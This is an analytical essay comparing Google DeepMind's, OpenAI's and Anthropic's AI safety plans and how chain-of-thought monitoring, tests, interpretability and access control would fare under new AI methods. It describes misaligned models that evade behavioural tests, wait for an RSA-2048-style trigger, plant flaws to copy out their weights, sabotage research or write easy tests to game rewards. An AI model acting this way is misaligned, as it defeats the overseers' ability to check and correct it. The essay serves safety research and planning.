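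Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. They suggest studying hybrids that keep part of the reasoning readable. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers a fallback in which developers train a second model to translate the first one's internal reasoning into text. Anthropic's tool for describing a model's internal activity in ordinary language is an early step toward this. But a translation needs checking in a way that the original text does not, because the monitored model uses its own text as working memory and doesn't use the translation.

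Researchers can estimate how much silent reasoning a model's design permits. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. The figures below are rough estimates of this depth for an imaginary 60-layer network, counting only layers.

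| How the network reasons | Longest stretch without readable text |
|---|---|
| It writes a fragment after each pass | 60 layers |
| It runs all its layers 8 times before each fragment | 480 layers |
| It feeds its internal result back 100 times before writing | About 6,000 layers |

The actual measure is more detailed, since a layer contains many operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on the opaque depth of Google's Gemma 3 models and released a program that does the same for other networks. They also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each fragment, probably have less opaque depth than models that use all of them. A change of design can therefore also reduce opaque depth.

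The calculation depends on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for this, and a measure that a developer can calculate before training, using the architecture, training recipe and intended use. Prompting and ordinary reinforcement learning don't change the measure, so a company could apply it when deciding whether to build a model. The researchers, at the nonprofit Redwood Research, want developers to track and publish the figure alongside direct tests of monitoring.

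### How much a model can do in a single step

Bowman argues that a misaligned model would struggle to pass all his checks. His argument relies partly on limits to the reasoning a model can do in a *forward pass*, which is one run through its layers that produces one fragment of text.

The evidence on model design supports him so far. Sheffield and colleagues find that among open-weight models, their measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Outsiders can't check the leading closed models in the same way, because their developers don't publish the designs. Redwood Research has proposed that companies disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow.

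But depth only limits silent reasoning, and a model can learn to do more within the same limit, just as a person who has memorised the multiplication table can do a harder sum in ten seconds than someone who hasn't. Anwar and colleagues write that recent frontier models have become capable enough without written reasoning to cast doubt on the future of monitoring that reasoning, citing Google's October report and November 2026 research by OpenAI. This evidence bears more directly on Bowman's assumption than slow growth in depth does, because the assumption is about what models can actually do in a forward pass.

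Larger and better-trained models get more done in each pass, so they can learn to do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, even if the architecture stays the same and training puts no pressure on the text. This weakens the argument that models need to think out loud. For the tasks a model can do silently, overseers have to rely on its habit of thinking out loud.

A developer can switch off the chain of thought and test which dangerous tasks the model can still do. The *Concrete Roadmap* requires such tests for any formal safety argument based on monitoring, because developers would have to establish that their models cannot cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone. This gives a company a clear point at which to stop relying on the chain of thought. Bowman could still use his other checks, such as inspecting a model's internal activity, but he would have to get more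 of the evidence from that inspection.

### Learning after release

Developers fix a model's weights when they finish training it, and every copy has the same weights. An audit of one copy therefore covers all of them, and its results stay relevant after release, although users can make the model more capable with better tools and prompts. If a thousand copies each kept updating their weights as they worked, the developer would soon have a thousand different models that it had never tested.

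Current models learn in a limited sense while in use. They can pick up a pattern from a few examples, or follow conventions from earlier in a long task. This *in-context learning* does not change the model's weights, but if it became much more powerful, it could cause goal drift, in which a model's goals change along with its concepts.

For example, suppose developers train a model to be honest with "the user". While working in a large organisation, the model comes to see its instructions as the product of many software agents, with no particular person behind them. The model still has the rule it learned, but the rule no longer determines whom it should be honest with, and nobody gave the model feedback on that question. Goal drift differs from *goal misgeneralisation*, which the plan does aim to handle. In goal misgeneralisation, a model behaves differently in an unfamiliar situation because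 training taught it a somewhat different goal from the intended one, and a wider range of training cases can help.

Shah and colleagues set goal drift aside because they judged that the reasoning models do while in use was much too weak to cause it. They cite a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra that AI would lag well behind people for a long time at *meta-learning*, the skill of learning new things efficiently. They also point to ARC-AGI, a benchmark designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

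That second piece of evidence was already weak when the plan came out in April 2025. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on a version of the test with unpublished puzzles, though it used a very large amount of compute. The organisers released a harder edition in March 2025, and in February 2026 Google announced that Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on it.

Grid puzzles are short, and the solver need not remember anything from one to the next, so these scores don't show that a model can rebuild its understanding of the world partway through a task. But Google DeepMind cited the benchmark as evidence that AI was poor at this skill, and the benchmark no longer supports that claim. Under the plan, developers are to keep monitoring meta-learning so that they notice when goal drift becomes plausible. Results like these are a good reason to reconsider how distant that risk is, as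 Mowshowitz suggested when he doubted that it was distant.

The plan also argued that the architecture of today's networks limits their step-by-step reasoning. The position paper qualifies this, because a Transformer that writes out its steps can reason through much longer sequences than one that does not. The limit is therefore strongest when a model reasons without writing out its steps.

If a model revised its concepts in writing, overseers would have a chance to notice. A design with powerful latent reasoning would be more dangerous, because it would remove both the architectural obstacle to goal drift and the text in which people might have seen the drift. Both safeguards depend on the same feature of the Transformer, so a planner who treats their loss as two separate risks will underestimate how much depends on that feature.

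*Continual learning*, in which a model keeps what it learns from one task to the next, is less developed. Hassabis counts it among the missing breakthroughs, and Oak Lab's agents are still only planned. Google DeepMind's plan includes a controlled form of learning after release, since Shah and colleagues list online training after deployment among the ways to correct a model's failures. With this training, unlike with Oak Lab's agents, the developer still chooses the feedback and can test the new version.

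A model's behaviour can change even while its weights stay fixed. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, needed extra training to remember its instructions. Forgetting an instruction is much simpler than acquiring a new understanding of the world, but it creates a similar problem for testing, because a model's behaviour in its first hour may be a poor guide to its behaviour in its fiftieth.

### Other risks that Google DeepMind defers

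Shah and colleagues leave several other risks for later on the same principle. They argue that precautions based on little evidence can prove unnecessary or even harmful, and that safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how a capability will arise. They rely on continuity to see these risks coming, provided that safety research speeds up along with everything else.

One deferred risk is an AI system that edits its own weights. Google DeepMind expects that, for the foreseeable future, AI will improve AI by doing the kinds of research that people do, such as designing and running experiments. Anthropic's disclosures about Claude's share of its research are consistent with that expectation. The distinction between doing research and editing weights is not entirely sharp, because an agent that prepares training data and starts a training run also changes a model's weights.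 But it does so through the ordinary training process, which developers can record, inspect and repeat. Direct editing could bypass the stages at which developers give feedback and run tests.

The plan covers the possibility that a misaligned model sabotages the research it carries out, and treats such sabotage like other harm from a misaligned agent.

The plan also leaves out superintelligence, which is a larger omission. It covers systems with concepts that unaided people would struggle to understand, as long as those systems are only moderately more capable than their overseers. Shah and colleagues expect more capable systems to have new abilities, including strong in-context learning, that will need safeguards nobody has yet designed. They hope for *bootstrapping*, in which each generation of aligned AI helps to align the next and does it better than people could.

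Only part of the plan supports bootstrapping, the hope that each model will help align its successor. Monitoring and computer security might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they can't make it do its best work on alignment, and developers may struggle to tell poor research from good. Bootstrapping therefore needs models that are actually aligned. Safeguards that help developers judge whether a model is aligned, including readable reasoning, matter more for the later stages than their modest place in the plan suggests.

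The plan's defences against misuse also depend on dangerous capabilities appearing in frontier models built by a few central developers. A company can then guard the weights, restrict who uses the model and refuse harmful requests. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this may stop being true. Dangerous capabilities could come from several easily reproduced components working together, and an attacker could then rebuild any protected component without its protections.

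GLM-5.1 improved without any change to its weights, which suggests that this concern is more than theoretical. The gains still required a strong model, so control over the best weights remains valuable. But as more of a system's ability comes from the software around the model, a developer can learn less about the danger by testing its own model alone, and can prevent less of it by restricting access to the model.

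## What the plans say they will do if the methods change

Developers could lose several safeguards even if they keep today's methods, and they would lose more if they abandoned those methods. Only Google DeepMind's plan discusses what would happen in that case. In it, Shah and colleagues think that a stall in progress would make their plan less necessary, while a new paradigm would force them to rethink it. OpenAI says in general terms that it will revise its views, and Bowman's two essays discuss failing safeguards but not new methods.

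| | What would count as a change | Who would notice | What would follow | Alternative prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's plan | Progress stalls, or another paradigm takes over | Not specified in the passage | Less need for the plan after a stall, a fundamental rethink after a shift | No second plan, though it calls other research worth funding |
| OpenAI's statement and Preparedness Framework | Significant new information about a danger | Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders | Revised list of dangers | None for a new method |
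| *The Checklist* | No clause on methods, but later on any nontrivial advance | Anthropic's staff | New tests, and a pause if safeguards are inadequate | Preparations for a pause |
| *Putting up Bumpers* | No clause on methods, but repeated failure or signs that the checks no longer work | The people running the audits | A change of plan | Help from early AGI with harder problems |

### A stall or a shift at Google DeepMind

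If progress slowed almost to a stop before AI became capable of severe harm, much of Google DeepMind's safety research would lose its relevance, but the danger it addresses would also be less pressing. Shah and colleagues say their approach would then "fail relatively gracefully".

This is partly true by definition, because a stall counts against their assumption only if it comes before AI is dangerous. If progress stalled later, dangerous models would still be in use and developers would still need the plan. A later stall may now be the more relevant case, since OpenAI has already rated two of its models Critical in cybersecurity. Defences against misuse might even become more important after such a stall, as less careful developers caught up with the leading ones.

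Shah and colleagues assess a stall and a shift separately, but a stall, though harmless in itself, could also help cause a shift, which is the serious failure. One of the paper's six claims is that few people will invest in alternatives while current methods keep yielding progress. If that progress stopped, the companies would still have enormous budgets and many skilled researchers, and they would have good reason to look for something new.

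They write that many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" after a shift in methods. They do not say who would decide that a shift had happened, or whether work on the new systems would stop while they reconsidered. The second omission matters more, because a company would probably adopt a new method because it worked better, and its competitors would be adopting it at the same time.

Smaller changes should disrupt the plan less. Shah and colleagues call it exploratory, expect it to evolve, and want it to keep working if the tools and agent software around a model change.

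### OpenAI's provisions for revision

OpenAI ends its 2025 statement by saying it is "open to being wrong" about how progress will unfold and about its own approach. It also expects to gather evidence that could change its view that more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence. It gives no examples of such evidence.

The Preparedness Framework has a procedure for revision. OpenAI periodically reviews its list of the dangers it tracks most closely, and also does so whenever it learns something significant. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI says it built revision into the framework so that the document could change as particular safety approaches became obsolete.

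A danger must meet five criteria to get on the list. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

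If the methods changed and nobody yet knew how to bring out a new system's abilities, a danger it posed might fail OpenAI's requirement that the capability be measurable, however serious the danger was. OpenAI could still put it on a second list, for dangers that need more research, but that list carries weaker obligations.

The framework's strictest rule, the halt at the Critical level, applies regardless of how a model works. The current rule on when to test would also cover a powerful new architecture, even if no one called it a breakthrough.

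### Anthropic's provisions for failure

Neither of Sam Bowman's essays specifies what should happen to Anthropic's safety work if methods change, but both have more general provisions that a new method could trigger. In the *Checklist*, he expects buffers between safety tests to become unsustainable once AI roughly matches human experts. He says Anthropic should then assess every nontrivial advance it learns of, whether from its own research, published work or what users do with its models. A new architecture would surely count as a nontrivial advance.

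He also wants Anthropic to be able to pause development until it has adequate safeguards, even if it has no idea how long that will take. He admits that a pause could threaten the company's survival, but argues that preparing for one could let the company recover from a pause that would otherwise destroy it. This is the most useful provision in either essay if the methods change, because it applies no matter why the safeguards are inadequate.

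*Putting up Bumpers* is more specific about how developers might discover that their checks have stopped working. Anthropic's essay gives three examples in a note:

- Tools for reading a model's internal activity show it reasoning carefully about how to evade several behavioural tests.
- A model misbehaves when testers stage an opportunity, but its internal activity looks harmless while it does so.
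- A model responds to evidence about its situation that testers can't fake.

Bowman links the last example to Paul Christiano's RSA-2048 problem, named after a 617-digit number that nobody is publicly known to have factored. A misaligned model could behave well until it saw the factors, which no tester could show it. Retraining the model and rerunning the same checks would not be enough in cases like these.

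The first two examples depend on tools that can read the model, and those tools might not work on an unfamiliar network. A new design could therefore weaken the checks and hide the evidence that they had weakened.

Bowman considers one way the field might change direction, with progress coming increasingly from investment in narrow areas instead of general improvement. Models might then become excellent at commercially valuable work without becoming good at safety research, and he says getting useful safety research out of them could become a top priority.

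Anthropic often revises its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It released version 3.0 in February 2026, citing more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026), and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). In an April amendment, it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. An outside reviewer may notice sooner than the inventors of a new method that the method has undermined an old argument for safety.

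*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment that the AI governance research centre GovAI wrote before the April amendment, found that the Risk Reports made Anthropic more transparent but still relied largely on self-reporting. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not keep, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

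### Whether to commit in advance

Bowman proposes testing a safety policy by imagining that another company adopts it and puts someone in charge who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, the company will still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see. He calls this the LeCun Test, after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic about such dangers.

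Google DeepMind's promise to reconsider and OpenAI's openness to being wrong would not constrain a sceptic in charge, who could decide that nothing important had changed. A rule with a measurable trigger would work better. For example, a company could require extra tests for any model that can reason for more than a set number of steps without writing readable text.

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he opposes most firm commitments, mainly because research keeps changing what the best action is. He was speaking for himself, not the company. Two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of adding alignment research to a model's pretraining data so that the model could help with such research. Many now want to remove it because it may teach a model how a malicious AI behaves and which safeguards it would have to evade.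 A company that had committed to adding it would now be following advice that researchers have reversed, even though the paradigm has not changed.

Shah also doubts that commitments bind anyone, because a company can abandon a promise it made in a blog post. He pointed out that Anthropic had already softened the language of its policy. He said this before version 3.0 of the policy dropped most uses of the word "commitment". He would rather have outside auditors who know the details and can judge what companies do.

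Auditors could respond to a method that nobody had foreseen, whereas a fixed rule might not cover it. But they would need access to the company, and their findings would need to have consequences. Shah was unsure that this was politically feasible. The two approaches could be combined to handle a change of methods, with a measurable trigger for a new review and auditors to judge the results.

Shah was more receptive to a rule about architecture. When the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Google DeepMind could limit how much its models reason without readable text, Shah said this was definitely doable. He would prefer an industry standard, so that no company had to act alone. This was his personal opinion and does not commit Google DeepMind.

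### What would change Shah's mind

Wiblin recorded the interview in December 2025, eight months after Google DeepMind published its plan. Shah said that he usually looks between three months and five years ahead, depending on the problem. He said that his team tries to anticipate what the coming models will need, and that the company might slow down, pause development or talk to governments if the team were not prepared. This answer is more concrete than the paper's passage on a paradigm shift, which does not mention a pause.

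He thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely. He would change his mind if monitors caught a model planting a security flaw so that it could copy its own weights out of the company. He does not find the good behaviour of current models very reassuring, because they do not yet pose the problems that first worried him, such as reasoning that people cannot follow. He is more cautious here than Bowman, who sees the record of current models as a reason to expect similar methods to work on early AGI.

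Shah also proposed a test for whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. He would look for an acceleration in a score that combines many benchmarks, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In December 2025 he thought the trend still looked linear. The index appears to have risen faster since then, so his test now gives more reason to take the possibility of such a feedback loop seriously.

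Shah does not treat the acceleration as conclusive, because he distinguishes better tools from additional researchers. Chip designers, for example, became far more productive when software replaced drawing by hand, yet progress in chips stayed on its old trend. He expects a runaway acceleration only when AI systems produce new ideas across all of AI research.

His median estimate was that monitoring readable reasoning would remain useful for about four more years. His team was already considering what to do afterwards, and planned to rely on broader measures to control models that might be misaligned. This comes closest to a prepared alternative, though it covers only the loss of readable reasoning, not a complete change of methods.

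Shah thinks the next model is unlikely to be surprisingly capable, so he considers a recent test of the previous model, with a safety buffer, usually sufficient before a release. He makes an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, which small changes in training can alter a lot. Relying on the previous model's test is reasonable within a series of similar models, but the first model of a new kind has no similar predecessor. A company that applied the same reasoning to that model would skip tests when they were most needed.

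A company might also struggle to respond quickly. Shah said that a model like Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, and that a change made for safety can unexpectedly damage something else. Google DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, although filters outside the model are easier to change. If the methods changed, it might have to replace many safeguards at once.

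AI could do much of that work. Shah expects it to speed up safety research too, as the plan also says. He is less hopeful about governance, because it needs different skills and people may be less willing to use AI for it.

### Which safeguards would carry over

How well a safeguard would work after a change in methods depends mostly on how much it relies on the model's internals or on how developers train the model. The table compares two possible changes. Developers might use a new kind of network but still train it before release, or they might build an agent that keeps learning from its own experience.

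| Safeguard | New network, trained before release | Agent that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Carries over | Carries over, but permissions need regular review |
| Capability tests | Mostly carry over, but forecasts start again | Results go out of date |
| Monitoring | Carries over for actions, less for reasoning and internal activity | The same, but normal behaviour keeps changing |
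| Amplified oversight | Carries over if developers supply the feedback | Covers only the feedback they still control |
| Robust training | The idea carries over, but developers must find new failures | Weak, because later learning can undo it |
| Interpretability | Needs mostly new tools | Needs new tools and repeated checks |

Access control would best survive a change in methods, because Google DeepMind borrowed it from computer security. It treats an AI system like an employee who may be disloyal. Shah described giving each agent its own identity and only a few permissions, and requiring it to justify in writing every request for more. If the agent lied, the written request would be evidence against it. None of this depends on how the agent works. An agent skilled at breaking into computers could defeat these controls, and Astra has shown that today's methods can already produce that skill.

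Measures that strengthen society's defences would also help if AI methods changed, because fixing the weaknesses in a power grid, for example, makes it harder to attack with any kind of AI. Google DeepMind's plan includes using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, and Bowman also wants companies to support such work.

Capability tests can be run on any system that can attempt the tasks, but a low score from a new kind of system would be harder to interpret. Testers have spent years learning which prompts, tools and extra training bring out a language model's full ability, and they would have to learn this again for a different system. Until they did, failure on a test would be weak evidence that the system could not do the task. Their safety buffers would also be unreliable, because they would have no earlier models of the same kind to forecast from.

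A shift to new methods could help with monitoring. Researchers on AI control distinguish *trusted* models, which are probably too weak to deceive their developers, from stronger *untrusted* ones. If a new kind of system replaced today's language models, the older models might serve as trusted monitors, since people would know them well and they would be unlikely to share the new system's particular faults. This would work only while the new system acted through text, code or commands that the language models could interpret.

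The history of amplified oversight is also encouraging. One of its main techniques is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. Researchers proposed it in 2018, before large language models dominated the field. Shah said such work had always assumed reinforcement learning would be important, years before companies used it to make reasoning models. Safety research can stay useful after the systems of its day are replaced if it depends on a feature that later systems share.

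Robust training, which involves searching for a model's failures, would suit any system that developers trained on feedback, but a new system would fail in different situations. If it kept learning during use, it could also lose what developers had taught it. Bowman's loop of checking and retraining would have a similar problem. Developers could restore an earlier copy of a continually learning agent, but would lose anything useful it had learned since.

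A change in methods would affect interpretability most, because researchers fit its tools closely to today's networks. General techniques, such as describing a model's internal activity in words, might still help, but researchers would have to build and check each new tool before they could trust its results.

### Researchers who expect different methods

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has long argued that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed building AI around a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of actions. The system would search for the sequence of actions that best met the objectives its designers had set. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that works on world models.

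LeCun thinks this design would be easier to control, because designers could build safety rules into the objectives and the system would have to satisfy them whenever it planned. Safety researchers would then spend less time rating answers and more time specifying objectives and checking the world model. But a good planner would also find any action that the objectives mistakenly favored. A rule against harming people works only if the system represents people and harm correctly, including in situations its designers never considered.

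In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton say they expect agents to learn mainly from experience. The paper appeared in April 2025, the same month as the safety plan of Google DeepMind, where Silver then worked. Silver and Sutton think human data will not take AI far beyond what people already know. Their agents would learn over months or years, and their rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results.

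Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to understand. They also see advantages for safety. An agent could notice that people were unhappy with its behaviour and adapt, and developers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. The time needed for experiments in the physical world would also slow progress. Gradual correction, like OpenAI's iterative deployment, would work less well if an agent learned to hide its mistakes or caused irreversible harm.

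This proposal conflicts with current safety work, including one of Google DeepMind's own techniques. Shah described a method in which an overseer rewards each step according to how good it looks in advance, regardless of later results. Suppose an agent writes easy tests for a program and then a bad program that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward the easy tests too, because they led to the final success. This method would not, so the agent has no incentive to set up the trick, even if the overseer would never have noticed it. The drawback is that the agent may not learn brilliant moves that the overseer can't recognise, and Silver and Sutton want agents to learn exactly those moves by experiencing their results.

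Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects a larger change in methods. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he describes the brain as a general learning system guided by a smaller, largely innate system that supplies drives and rewards. He thinks future AGI will probably work in a similar way. In two 2025 essays called *Foom & Doom*, he argues that such AGI may need far less computation than current methods and could go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability with little further research.

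If Byrnes is right, both of Google DeepMind's main assumptions would fail. The new system would not resemble today's models, and there would be no long series of weaker versions to learn from. If a small group could build it cheaply, controls inside the leading companies might not apply to it. Byrnes therefore studies how innate drives produce kindness and other social instincts in humans, and what reward function might produce them in an AI. He has criticised both LeCun's proposal and Silver and Sutton's for leaving this problem unsolved.

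LeCun's system and Silver and Sutton's agents, like Oak Lab's agents, might count as continuations of the current paradigm. If so, the passage on reconsidering the plan would not apply to them. Byrnes's idea fits the definition of the current paradigm less well, because it may not depend on scaling up computation. A better trigger for reconsidering the plan would be the loss of a feature that a safeguard needs, such as fixed weights or feedback that developers control.

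The progress of language models since 2022 counts against the view that they were close to their limits, but it does not rule out a better method. Someone could expect language models to become transformative and still expect another method to overtake them later.

### Replies to those who expect a shift

Google DeepMind makes the practical argument that safeguards require some picture of how developers will build AI. Byrnes and LeCun can accept this, because each has such a picture. The argument is a reason not to plan for every possible kind of AI, but it does not show that a planner should choose today's methods over a specific alternative.

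Timing is a better reason for the plans to focus on today's methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's methods have a 10% chance of producing transformative AI each year, and that a rival method needs five years to mature and then has the same chance. Transformative AI arrives within five years in 41% of cases, always through today's methods. In the other 59%, the two methods are equally likely to produce it first. The rival method therefore produces it first about 30% of the time, but never in the first five years, when developers have the least time to prepare.

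A planner who accepted these numbers should prepare for today's methods first. But most of the cases come after the first five years, and half of those need different safeguards. If those safeguards would take ten years to develop, researchers can't wait to see which method succeeds before starting on them. Byrnes would also dispute the five years of warning, because he thinks a new method might look unimpressive until shortly before it became dangerous.

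Longer-term research could go on alongside the companies' plans, and Google DeepMind supports this in principle. But Shah said that his team already knows many useful things to do, and that the harder part is building them into Gemini. Over the previous year or two, he said, the team had increasingly needed people to put obvious measures into practice, more than people looking for an ideal solution. This focus makes sense for a plan that must be ready at any moment, but it leaves most preparation for a different kind of AI to researchers outside the company, such as Byrnes.
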